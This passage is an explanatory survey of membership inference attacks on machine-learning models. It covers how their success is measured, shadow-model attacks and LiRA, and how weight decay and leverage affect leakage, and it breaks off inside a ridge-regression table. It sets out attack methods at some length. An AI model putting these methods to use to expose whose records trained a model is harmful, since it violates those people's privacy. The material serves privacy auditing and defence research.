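# Defences against membership inference: what regularisation, weight decay and differentially private training remove, and what they leave

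## Membership inference and how its success is measured

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the record, such as a photograph, a shopping history or a medical file, and can usually only submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. Geneticists had already asked the same question about published genome statistics when Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Developers now also run these attacks on their own models as privacy audits. Brännvall (2026) notes in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* that such an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a stronger attack may succeed where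 a weaker one failed.

The clearest case of harm is in medicine. A hospital might train a model to recommend drug doses using only the files of its HIV patients. Anyone who has a patient's file and learns that it was in the training data would then also learn that the patient has HIV, even if the file omits the diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on hospital discharge records from Texas, each with 6,170 yes-or-no features covering injuries, diagnoses, procedures and personal details. They used Google's cloud service to train a model on 10,000 of these records to predict a patient's main procedure. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack classified as members really were members, compared with 50% from random guessing.

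The harm from a successful attack depends on what the attacker already knows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that an attack can expose where a patient received care, but that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy risk, especially with de-identified data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) go further in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argue that if the training data cover only part of a population, someone else with the same known attributes could be the real member, and that if the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This objection is strongest when the attacker knows only a few common attributes, and weaker when the attacker has a detailed hospital file, which is unlikely to match anyone else.

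### Training, overfitting and the two gaps

The models in most of this research are classifiers. A classifier takes a record and returns a number for each possible class, called its confidence in that class. The confidences add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, in many small steps that lower its loss, a measure of error, on the training records. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, so a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0.

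A model with enough weights can overfit, which means it keeps lowering this loss by fitting accidents of the training records, such as mislabelled examples, that do not hold for the wider population. To detect overfitting, developers hold back some records as a test set and compare the model's results on the training and test sets. The accuracy gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The loss gap is the average loss on test records minus the average loss on training records. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define overfitting as the loss gap averaged over possible training sets.

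Accuracy measures only whether the top class is right, so two models with similar gaps in accuracy between training and test data can have very different gaps in loss. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and reached 99.94% accuracy on training images and 93.63% on test images. On a dataset of shopping records, the figures were 99.70% and 94.91%. The accuracy gaps were similar, at 6.3 and 4.8 percentage points, but the average loss on the photographs rose from 0.0032 in training to 0.2272 in testing, a factor of 71, while on the shopping records it rose from 0.1096 to 0.1861, a factor of 1.7. The image model was almost fully confident on nearly every training photograph and much less confident on new ones.

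### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who controls the training:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, from the population at large.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model, and knows what the population looks like.
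4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

A fair coin decides whether the attacker is given a record from the training set or another record from the same population. The attacker can't expect to guess correctly more than half the time from the record alone, so any higher success rate comes from information obtained through the model.

Two rates describe the attacker's answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly names as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly named as members. Membership advantage is the difference between them:

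advantage = TPR − FPR = 2 × (attack accuracy) − 1

An attacker who correctly identifies 70% of members and wrongly labels 40% of non-members as members has an advantage of 0.3. If members and non-members are equally common, the attacker is right 65% of the time. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

### Four attacks

Most attacks compute a score for the record from the model's output and then compare it with a threshold, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes. They differ in how much work goes into the score and in whether they use the same threshold for every record.

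In a loss-threshold attack, the attacker submits a record to the model, computes the loss from the model's confidence in the correct label, and answers "member" if the loss is below a fixed value. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The attack needs one query and no extra models. Yeom and colleagues found that a very simple attack of this kind did almost as well as the far more elaborate method of Shokri and colleagues.

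In the more elaborate method, the attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, to learn how membership affects a model's outputs. The attacker first gathers or synthesises records that resemble the target's training data, then trains the shadow models and notes which records went into each. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of others, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labelled outputs to train a classifier, called an attack model, for each class. Finally, the attacker submits the record in question to the target and passes the output to the attack model for that record's class.

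Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. They attacked a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 types and had 99.9% training accuracy and 65.9% test accuracy. Of the records they named as members, 93.5% were members. For a model that predicted income from census data, with 84.8% training accuracy and 84.2% test accuracy, the figure was 50.3%, no better than guessing. Leakage did not depend on the accuracy gap alone. One Amazon-trained shopping model had a gap of about 50 points but leaked less than Google's, which had a gap of 34.

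*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of models an attacker has to train. The attacker splits the available data in half, trains a single shadow model on one half, and saves that model's three highest confidence values for every record in both halves. The attacker then trains a single attack model on these triples, each labelled by the half it came from, and uses it to judge whether a record is a member from the target's three highest values for that record. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 classes, this attack had a precision (the share of records judged to be members that are members) and a recall (another name for the TPR) of 0.95 each. The earlier method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. The target was easy to attack because its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy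 by 78 points.

**The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA).** A single threshold treats all records alike, yet a typical photograph of a lorry gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while an odd one may get a low loss only if it was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore test each record against its own history:

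1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Read each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Query the target, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
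5. Answer "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an odd photograph's values centre on 4 when it is in the training data and on 0 when it is not, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target value of 3.5 (a confidence of 0.971) is then about 400 times as likely if the photograph is a member. Suppose a typical photograph's values centre on 5 when it is in the training data and on 4.8 when it is not, with the same standard deviation. A target value of 5 (a confidence of 0.993) is then only 1.02 times as likely if the photograph is a member. The loss threshold would wrongly rank the typical photograph as the more likely member, because its confidence is higher and its loss is therefore lower.

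Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 shadow models, and the same set can be used to test every record. In an "offline" version that needs less computation, the attacker trains only models without the record, ahead of time, and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. The curves become unreliable with few shadow models. Brännvall notes that with eight, each estimate of spread is based on about four values, and simpler attacks that estimate fewer quantities per record tend to do better.

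### Averages and confident identifications

Early studies mostly reported attack accuracy, the share of correct answers on equal numbers of members and non-members. Others report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the attacker loosens the threshold for calling a record a member. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the attack separates members from non-members perfectly. Both measures average over all records, and Carlini and colleagues argue that privacy should not be measured by an average.

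Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and tosses a coin for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05% and an advantage of 0.001. In a population of 100,000, however, only Attack A establishes anyone's membership with certainty, and it does so for 100 people. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as 0.1% of them. Guessing at an FPR of 0.1% identifies 0.1% of members.

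Real attacks show the same divergence. Carlini and colleagues ran several against CIFAR-10 models, with these results:

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Many shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The loss threshold's accuracy comes from recognising non-members. It was right about every image in the 1% with the highest loss, but only 48% of those in the 1% with the lowest loss, where membership should be most certain. The third attack, from Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about unusual images, and its overall accuracy is barely above chance. Yet with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, its rates correspond to 550 members correctly identified and 25 non-members wrongly labelled as members.

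AUC can mislead in the same way. When Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 models with several techniques to reduce overfitting, one offline version of LiRA had an AUC of 49%, about the same as random guessing, but still identified 1.5% of members at 0.1% FPR. Membership advantage is accuracy on another scale, so a defence can likewise bring it close to zero while a few records remain exposed.

Low false-positive rates do not settle how far an attacker can trust an accusation, because outside the game members are usually rare. If a fraction π of the candidates are members, the precision is

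π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the outlier attack's precision is 96%. If only one candidate in ten is a member, its precision falls to 71%. At that same rate, LiRA's precision falls to 90% at an FPR of 0.1% but stays above 99% at 0.001%. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. They also require that the attack be computationally practical and that the target model be accurate and not overfit. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met every condition, and they conclude that the threat is weak. LiRA did meet the precision requirement on several datasets, but they criticise the amount of computation it needs and the models it attacked.

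Average measures are still useful in some cases. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends accuracy where a false accusation and a missed member are about equally harmful, and the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) where false accusations do more harm.

### Three families of defence

Defences fall into three families. Regularisation changes training so that the model fits the general pattern more than the individual records. Its best-known form is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Altering outputs leaves the trained model unchanged but restricts or distorts what the attacker sees, for example by rounding the confidence values or returning only the predicted class. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change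 the outcome of training. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. In the basic definition of differential privacy, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

Shokri and colleagues tried the first two families on their shopping data, where the attack on an undefended model was right 92% of the time. Rounding confidences to one decimal place lowered that to 89%, and releasing only the predicted class lowered it to 66%. Moderate weight decay lowered it to 77% and raised the model's test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A penalty ten times as large lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, with the model's test accuracy at 63%. On the hospital data, the strongest penalty lowered the attack's accuracy from 83% to 52% but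 reduced the model's test accuracy much more than on the shopping data, from 55% to 35%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the attack could still identify a few patients with near certainty.

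## Where the membership signal comes from

### The correctness-only attack

The simplest membership inference attack uses only the model's predicted class. The attacker submits a record and answers "member" if the model classifies it correctly and "non-member" if it does not. The attacker then recognises a member whenever the model is right about a training record, so the true-positive rate equals the training accuracy. The attacker wrongly accuses a non-member whenever the model is right about a new record, so the false-positive rate equals the test accuracy. Therefore

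advantage = TPR − FPR = training accuracy − test accuracy = accuracy gap

If a model has 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, an attacker who labels every correctly classified example a member will label all the members and 60% of the non-members this way, which gives an advantage of 0.4. The whole advantage comes from non-members that the model gets wrong. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker's overall accuracy is 70%, but only 62.5% of the examples labelled as members really are members. The attacker can't be more selective, because a predicted class provides no score to threshold.

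This crude attack gives a lower bound on leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) argues that a defence cannot be effective unless it closes the accuracy gap, because this attack will still work even if the defence weakens others. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) derives the best strategy for an attacker who knows only the training accuracy, the test accuracy and the share of the data used for training. The strategy needs no trained attack model, yet its accuracy was very often comparable with that of the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues.

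Confidence values can still make an attack much more precise. Against the Google-trained shopping model, Shokri and colleagues reached a precision of 93.5% by using them, whereas the correctness-only attack would reach 60%.

### From accuracy to loss

Yeom and colleagues extended the argument from right and wrong answers to losses. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound B. The attacker computes the record's loss and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, so a record with zero loss always counts as a member and a record with the maximum loss never does. On average, the attacker gives this answer for non-members at a rate of (average test loss)/B and for members at a rate of (average training loss)/B. The difference between those rates is the advantage:

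advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B = loss gap / B

If losses can run from 0 to 5 and average 0.1 on training data and 0.6 on test data, the advantage is 0.1. If each mistake scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0, B is 1 and the advantage equals the accuracy gap. The theorem guarantees that a loss gap, averaged over possible training sets, gives some attacker an advantage, but it does not limit how much advantage a better attacker could have. It also does not apply directly to the usual loss for classifiers, which grows without limit as the confidence in the correct class approaches zero.

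Yeom and colleagues also analysed regression, where a model predicts a number. They assumed the model's errors follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_S for members and a larger σ_D for non-members. The best rule is to answer "member" when the error's magnitude is below the point where the two curves cross. If σ_D is twice σ_S, that point is 1.36σ_S. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors below it, which gives an advantage of 0.32. The advantage is zero when the standard deviations are equal and approaches 1 as the ratio of σ_D to σ_S grows.

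The measured advantage roughly agreed with this theory for linear and tree models when the attacker knew both spreads. The data used to train these models included the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Image networks followed the curve less closely because their losses don't have this shape. An attacker who compared each record's loss with the average training loss had a precision of 50.5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, and found over 99% of members in each case.

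### Leakage without overfitting

So overfitting is sufficient for leakage. Yeom and colleagues also proved that it is not necessary, with a counterexample in which the supplier of the training software colludes with the attacker. The two share secret keys, each of which turns any record into a random-looking input with a random-looking label. In their experiments they used three keys:

1. For every training record, the software generates three scrambled inputs with their labels and adds them to the training data.
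2. The software trains the model on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.
3. To test a record, the attacker scrambles it with the same keys and submits the three results to the model.
4. The attacker answers "member" if the model returns all three expected labels.

A dishonest supplier can train a network to reveal its members through its responses to scrambled inputs. With ten classes, a non-member passes this membership test by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. In large enough networks, the advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100, although the gap between training and test accuracy was under 2 percentage points on MNIST and at least 80 on CIFAR-100. The manipulation lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points. The accuracy gap doesn't reflect what the network has stored about the scrambled inputs, because an ordinary test set contains none of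 them. This proves that a model can leak membership without overfitting, but the attack requires a dishonest supplier, so honest training might still be safe.

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, also found leakage under honest training. They attacked networks whose training and test accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, and they targeted only a few records. To choose them, they trained reference models on other data and looked for records with few neighbours, meaning that few other records produced similar outputs. They then compared the target model's loss on each chosen record with its losses in reference models trained without it. They classified the record as a member only if the target's loss was lower than about 99% of those losses. They tested the attack for each record on 100 target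 models, half of which had been trained on that record.

| Data | Records attacked | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision | Share of members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 591 | 42 | 93.4% | 73.9% |
| Breast-cancer cell samples | 5 of 200 | 8 | 1 | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| Census records | 13 of 20,000 | 34 | 12 | 73.9% | 5.2% |

The result for digits is solid, since Long and colleagues still made 195 correct accusations and no false ones with a much stricter cut-off. The precision for cancer samples was calculated from only nine accusations. The exposed records are a small minority in all three datasets. In the digits they are 0.08% of the candidates, too few to affect an accuracy gap much.

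Long and colleagues trace the leakage to what they call unique influence. A record has unique influence if adding it to the training data changes the model's outputs in a way that no other likely record would. A strong influence is not enough if a near-duplicate would have had the same effect, because the attacker can't tell which of the two was in the training data. The influence can also show up on other inputs. For one census record, querying the record itself identified none of the models trained on it at the 1% cut-off. By combining each model's outputs on 15 other inputs, Long and colleagues identified 14% of those models with no false positives.

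The attack also found more members after longer training. After 1,000 rounds, the digit network had 97% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy; after 10,000 rounds, it had 99% and 98%. The gap was one percentage point both times, but the share of members found rose from 6% to 74%, and precision rose from 72% to 93%. Part of this rise may come from the choice of targets, since the selection rule picked 28 records in the shorter run and 16 in the longer one. Weight decay, tested with a looser rule, reduced the number of selected records from 52 to one. That record was still identifiable in 55% of the models trained on it, again with no false positives.

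### Variance, bias and centroid distance

If the gap is an incomplete account of leakage, other properties of the model must matter too. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, measured several of them by training the same kind of network on many separate samples of data. Write f_D(x) for the list of confidences that a model trained on dataset D gives for record x, and f̄(x) for the average of that list over many training sets. The correct label y is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For a model trained with squared-error loss,

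variance = average of ‖f_D(x) − f̄(x)‖²

bias = average loss − variance

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of a list of numbers. Baluta and colleagues compute both quantities separately for members and non-members.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct label is (1, 0). For a new record, a model from one training run returns (0.9, 0.1) and a model from another returns (0.5, 0.5). The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), and each model's squared distance from it is 0.08, which is the variance. The squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, so the average loss is 0.26. Subtracting the variance leaves a bias of 0.18, which is also the squared distance from the average prediction to the correct label. The bias always equals this distance for non-members, because the training sets are independent of the record. It can differ for members, because models trained on a record are not a random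 selection of all the models, and bias is then only the average loss minus the variance.

Variance can help or hinder an attacker. When it is high, a model's predictions depend heavily on which records were in its training data, and the attacker is trying to detect this dependence. But shadow models trained on other samples then resemble the target less, so they predict its behaviour less accurately. Baluta and colleagues use variance to measure this resemblance, and their causal estimates of its effect differ by attack and by loss function.

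Bias contributes to the membership signal when it differs between members and non-members. A network too simple to fit its training data has high bias on both, so both get similarly high losses. A flexible network can have low bias on its training records and higher bias on new ones, and a loss threshold will then separate them.

Centroid distance compares the model's outputs directly, without using the correct labels:

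centroid distance = ‖average output on members − average output on non-members‖

Baluta and colleagues average this distance over many training sets. A large distance means the outputs form two well-separated clusters, which makes it easier for an attack model to learn a boundary between them. But the formula averages the outputs before comparing them, so differences can cancel out. Suppose two classes are equally common and the model always returns a confidence of 1 for the correct class on members and 0.8 on non-members. Both averages are then (0.5, 0.5), and the distance is zero, even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. Sorting each output's confidences from highest to lowest before averaging, as in the attack of Salem and colleagues, gives averages of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) and a distance of 0.28.

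### How well the gap predicts leakage

The accuracy gap predicts average attack accuracy well. Baluta and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 between the gap and the accuracy of the attack with many shadow models. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* reports that most attacks become more accurate as the gap grows, across datasets, network designs and training methods.

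A strong overall correlation between the generalisation gap and attack accuracy can be misleading. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Baluta and colleagues trained two network designs at several sizes. Attack accuracy rose with the gap when they pooled all the networks, but within each design it fell as the gap widened. The overall trend came from differences between the designs, which affected both the gap and the leakage.

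Confident identification of members follows the gap less closely. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, trained ten image-network designs on four datasets and attacked them with LiRA. They then tested how well cheaper statistics predicted LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, using a straight-line fit for each:

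| Statistic | Extra models to train | Variation in LiRA's success explained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members recognised by a loss threshold | 0 | 94% |
| RMIA, a low-cost attack | 2 | 91% |
| AUC of the loss-threshold attack | 0 | 80% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 68% |

RMIA compares the target record with other records from the population and works with few reference models (also called shadow models). The statistic in the top row is the share of non-members whose loss exceeds a threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed. Its success is surprising, because it counts non-members while LiRA identifies members. Dodd and colleagues explain it by what training does to difficult records. These records have high losses when they are left out of the training data, and so form a long tail in the non-members' distribution. Training on them lowers their losses, which shortens the members' tail. The share of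 non-members beyond the members' tail therefore indicates how many members training has moved to low losses. LiRA identifies these members best, because their losses are low in the target model and high in models trained without them. The accuracy gap reflects only a difference between averages, and can be the same whether training changed a few records greatly or many records slightly.

### A shift in the mean and a collapse of uncertainty

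LiRA takes the ratio of two bell curves for each record, one for models trained with it and one for models trained without it. Carlini and colleagues explain that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a ratio gives the best test at any fixed false-positive rate. Training on a record can change the ratio by moving the curve's mean or shrinking its variance.

Dodd and colleagues separate these effects in Gaussian process regression, a method that gives both a predicted value and an uncertainty for every input. Let μ_in and σ_in be the predicted mean and standard deviation at a record after training with it, and μ_out and σ_out the same quantities after training without it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the record's true value y is

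½ ln(σ_out² / σ_in²) + (y − μ_out)² / 2σ_out² − (y − μ_in)² / 2σ_in²

The first term measures how much the uncertainty shrinks. When the two variances are equal, this term is zero, and the remaining terms measure only the shift in the mean.

Suppose the true value is 1, and training on the record moves the prediction from 0 to 0.9. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the ratio is only 1.6, which is weak evidence of membership. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the ratio is 10. The prediction moves by the same amount in both cases, but the second gives the attacker much stronger evidence.

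Image classifiers tend to show strong collapse, according to Dodd and colleagues, because each photograph carries fairly distinctive information. They found much less collapse in five GPT-2 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Large text collections contain many near-duplicates, so the rest of the data already largely determines how the model treats a given passage. Members' and non-members' losses had similar, nearly symmetrical distributions without a long tail. For these models, the AUC of a simple loss threshold predicted LiRA's success well, but five models from one family are limited evidence for a general rule.

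The fitted line for images had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points on the full set of models, but 6.4 points when Dodd and colleagues predicted results for a dataset they had left out of the fit. CIFAR-100 was especially hard to predict when left out, because the line had to extend beyond the range of the other datasets.

### Why studies of the gap disagree

Comparisons across datasets and model designs don't show how much the accuracy gap matters when both are fixed. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, therefore trained over 1,000 models of a single design on the same CIFAR images, varying only the training method. LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR rose clearly with the accuracy gap, which predicted leakage better than test accuracy. Among models with the same test accuracy, the attack's success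 varied by a factor of up to 100.

The share of members that LiRA identified also varied by up to ten times among models with the same accuracy gap. Some results ran against the trend. A network trained on unaltered images had a gap of 23.5 points, and LiRA identified 19.6% of its members. One trained with added mirror images had a wider gap, 26.2 points, but LiRA identified only 4.5%. Replacing the accuracy gap with the loss gap gave a smoother trend, but the tenfold variation remained.

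Rahmani and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues found up to 100-fold differences in vulnerability between models with similar train-test gaps, and that more accurate models were more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the earlier models had different training and test sets, so the attacks targeted records of different difficulty. This is plausible, because LiRA's success at low false-positive rates depends heavily on which records are attacked, but Rahmani and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment to test it.

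Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, instead matched the gap across a conventional image classifier and a network that also learned to reconstruct its input. Both had a gap of 15.6 points on CIFAR-10, but LiRA's AUC was 69.6% on the conventional network and 63.5% on the other. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA identified 1.4% of members in the conventional network and 0.3% in the other. Among models of the reconstructing type, the gap had a correlation of 0.60 with LiRA's AUC but only 0.07 with its true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR.

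Part of the disagreement comes from how much the gap varied in each study. Rahmani and colleagues changed the training method, which produced a wide range of gaps and made any effect of the gap easier to detect. Brown and colleagues compared models trained by the same method on different random halves of the data. The gaps of these models probably varied little, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

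How closely the gap tracks attack success also depends on how success is measured. The gap is an average, so it tracks other averages, such as attack accuracy and AUC, better than it tracks how well an attack can confidently identify a minority of records. Models with equal gaps can differ greatly in the share of records that are exposed. In linear regression, for example, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) finds that a record's expected loss gap depends mainly on its squared error multiplied by its leverage, which is how strongly the record's own label affects the model's prediction for it.

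These explanations do not account for the tenfold variation that Rahmani and colleagues found. Their models shared a design, a training set and a measure of leakage, so differences in the records under attack cannot be the cause. Uncertainty might have collapsed to different degrees in different models, but Rahmani and colleagues did not measure this. The matched pair is also hard to interpret, because the two networks differed in design, loss function and test accuracy. Brown and colleagues retrained the reconstructing design with the conventional network's loss function and without the reconstruction task, and the share of members identified rose from 0.3% to 3.0%. But the gap also widened, from 15.6 to 26.5 points, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training objective from that of overfitting.

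## Weight decay and the variance of predictions

With weight decay, training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where L(w) is the average loss on the training records for a model with weights w, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves the weights in small steps against the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so with a step size of η each step is

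w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

With weight decay, each training step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and then adjusts it to fit the data. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, the multiplier is 0.99995. If fitting the data no longer changed a weight, the weight would shrink by 39% over 10,000 steps.

Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if the training records keep pushing it in the same direction. A pattern that many records share supplies this push in almost any sample, while a coincidence among a few records supplies a weak push that would be absent or different in another sample. The penalty mostly removes what the model learned from coincidences, which lowers the variance of its predictions, meaning how much they depend on which sample the developer drew.

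The same rule shows why members still leave a trace in the weights. Training converges when the two terms cancel, so ∇L + λw = 0, or w = −∇L/λ. Since ∇L is the average of one gradient per training record, the final weights are a sum of contributions from members alone. A larger λ makes this sum smaller but does not remove any member's contribution.

### Leverage in ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay, and it is simple enough to work out the effect on a single record exactly. Suppose a model predicts wx from one feature x, and training minimises the sum of squared errors plus λw². The solution is w = Σxⱼyⱼ / (S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared features. (This λ is weighed against a sum of errors, so its values are not comparable with those used for neural networks, where the loss is an average.)

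Take one record with feature x and label y, and let C be the sum of xⱼyⱼ over all the other records. If the record is in the training data, the weight is (C + xy) / (S + λ). If it is left out, the weight is C / (S − x² + λ). Multiplying each weight by x and subtracting the result from y gives the two errors, and a little algebra shows that

member error = (1 − h) × non-member error, where h = x² / (S + λ)

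The quantity h is the record's leverage. If the record's label rises by 1, the model's prediction for that record rises by h. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* uses this identity for regression without a penalty. The identity also holds with a penalty, because the penalty is the same whether or not the record is in the data. With several features, the leverage is xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, where the rows of X are the training records and I is the identity matrix.

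The table is for a record with x² = 4 in a training set with S = 10. The last three columns give the expected error on a new record with x = 2, assuming the true slope is 1 and the training labels have noise with variance 1.

| Penalty λ | Leverage | Member's squared error ÷ non-member's | Variance | Squared bias | Variance + squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
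| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.004 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

No finite penalty removes the signal, because h stays above zero for any record whose feature is not zero. A penalty of 90 comes close, but it shrinks the weight to a tenth of its unpenalised value, so the model predicts about 0.2 where the right answer is 2. The most accurate model here has a penalty of 1, which raises the error ratio only from 0.36 to 0.40. A developer who tuned the penalty for accuracy would therefore leave nearly all the signal. Shokri and colleagues found the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy with their hospital data.

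Records with high leverage keep most of their signal under weight decay. Suppose one record has x² = 400 and the squares of the others add up to 6. Its leverage is 0.99 without a penalty and 0.81 with a penalty of 90. With that penalty, its squared error as a member is still only 4% of what it would be as a non-member. This fits the result of Long and colleagues, who could still identify one unusual digit after applying weight decay.

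With many features, the penalty shrinks the weights of some patterns more than others. If a pattern has a sum of squares s across the training data, ridge regression keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of its unpenalised weight. With λ = 10, a pattern with s = 1,000 keeps 99% and one with s = 1 keeps 9%. The weights of rare patterns vary most from sample to sample, so a moderate penalty can lower the variance a good deal with little harm to the common patterns.

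The error ratio does not settle how easy a record is to detect, because a large percentage change in a tiny error is hard to see. For regression without a penalty, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* derives the expected difference between a record's loss as a non-member and its loss as a member. With n records and p features, it is approximately

2 × ε² × h̄ / (n − p)

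where ε is the distance of the label from the true line and h̄ measures how unusual the record's features are in the population. Any one record's risk therefore falls as the training set grows.

The same paper tests whether leverage can find exposed records in neural networks, by treating the last layer as a linear model. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of images with the highest scores included 63% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA, compared with 54% when the ranking used training loss alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 37% and 24%. For ridge regression on Californian house prices, where the theory fits best, they were only 13% and 12%, probably because the dataset has thousands of records and few features, so every record has low leverage and the risks differ little.

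### When lower variance helps the attacker

A loss-threshold attack weakens as the errors of members and non-members become more alike. LiRA, however, depends on how far its two bell curves overlap. If they have the same spread, the attack's power depends only on

d = shift between the two means / spread

The greatest possible advantage is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the shift divided by the spread and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a shift of 2 and a spread of 1, the advantage is 0.68, and LiRA finds 14% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If a defence cuts the shift to 1 and leaves the spread alone, these figures fall to 0.38 and 2%. But if it cuts the shift to 1.5 and the spread to 0.5, they rise to 0.87 and 46%. Retraining on another sample changes the model's outputs, and this variation hides the effect of any one record, so a defence that lowers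 the variance leaves that effect less hidden.

In the ridge example, the penalty reduces the spread faster than it reduces the shift. Suppose the record with x = 2 has a label of 4, which is 2 above the true line. The other records have fixed features whose squares add up to 6, and only their labels vary from one sample to the next.

| Penalty λ | Mean prediction as non-member | Mean prediction as member | Shift | Spread as non-member | Shift ÷ spread |
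|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

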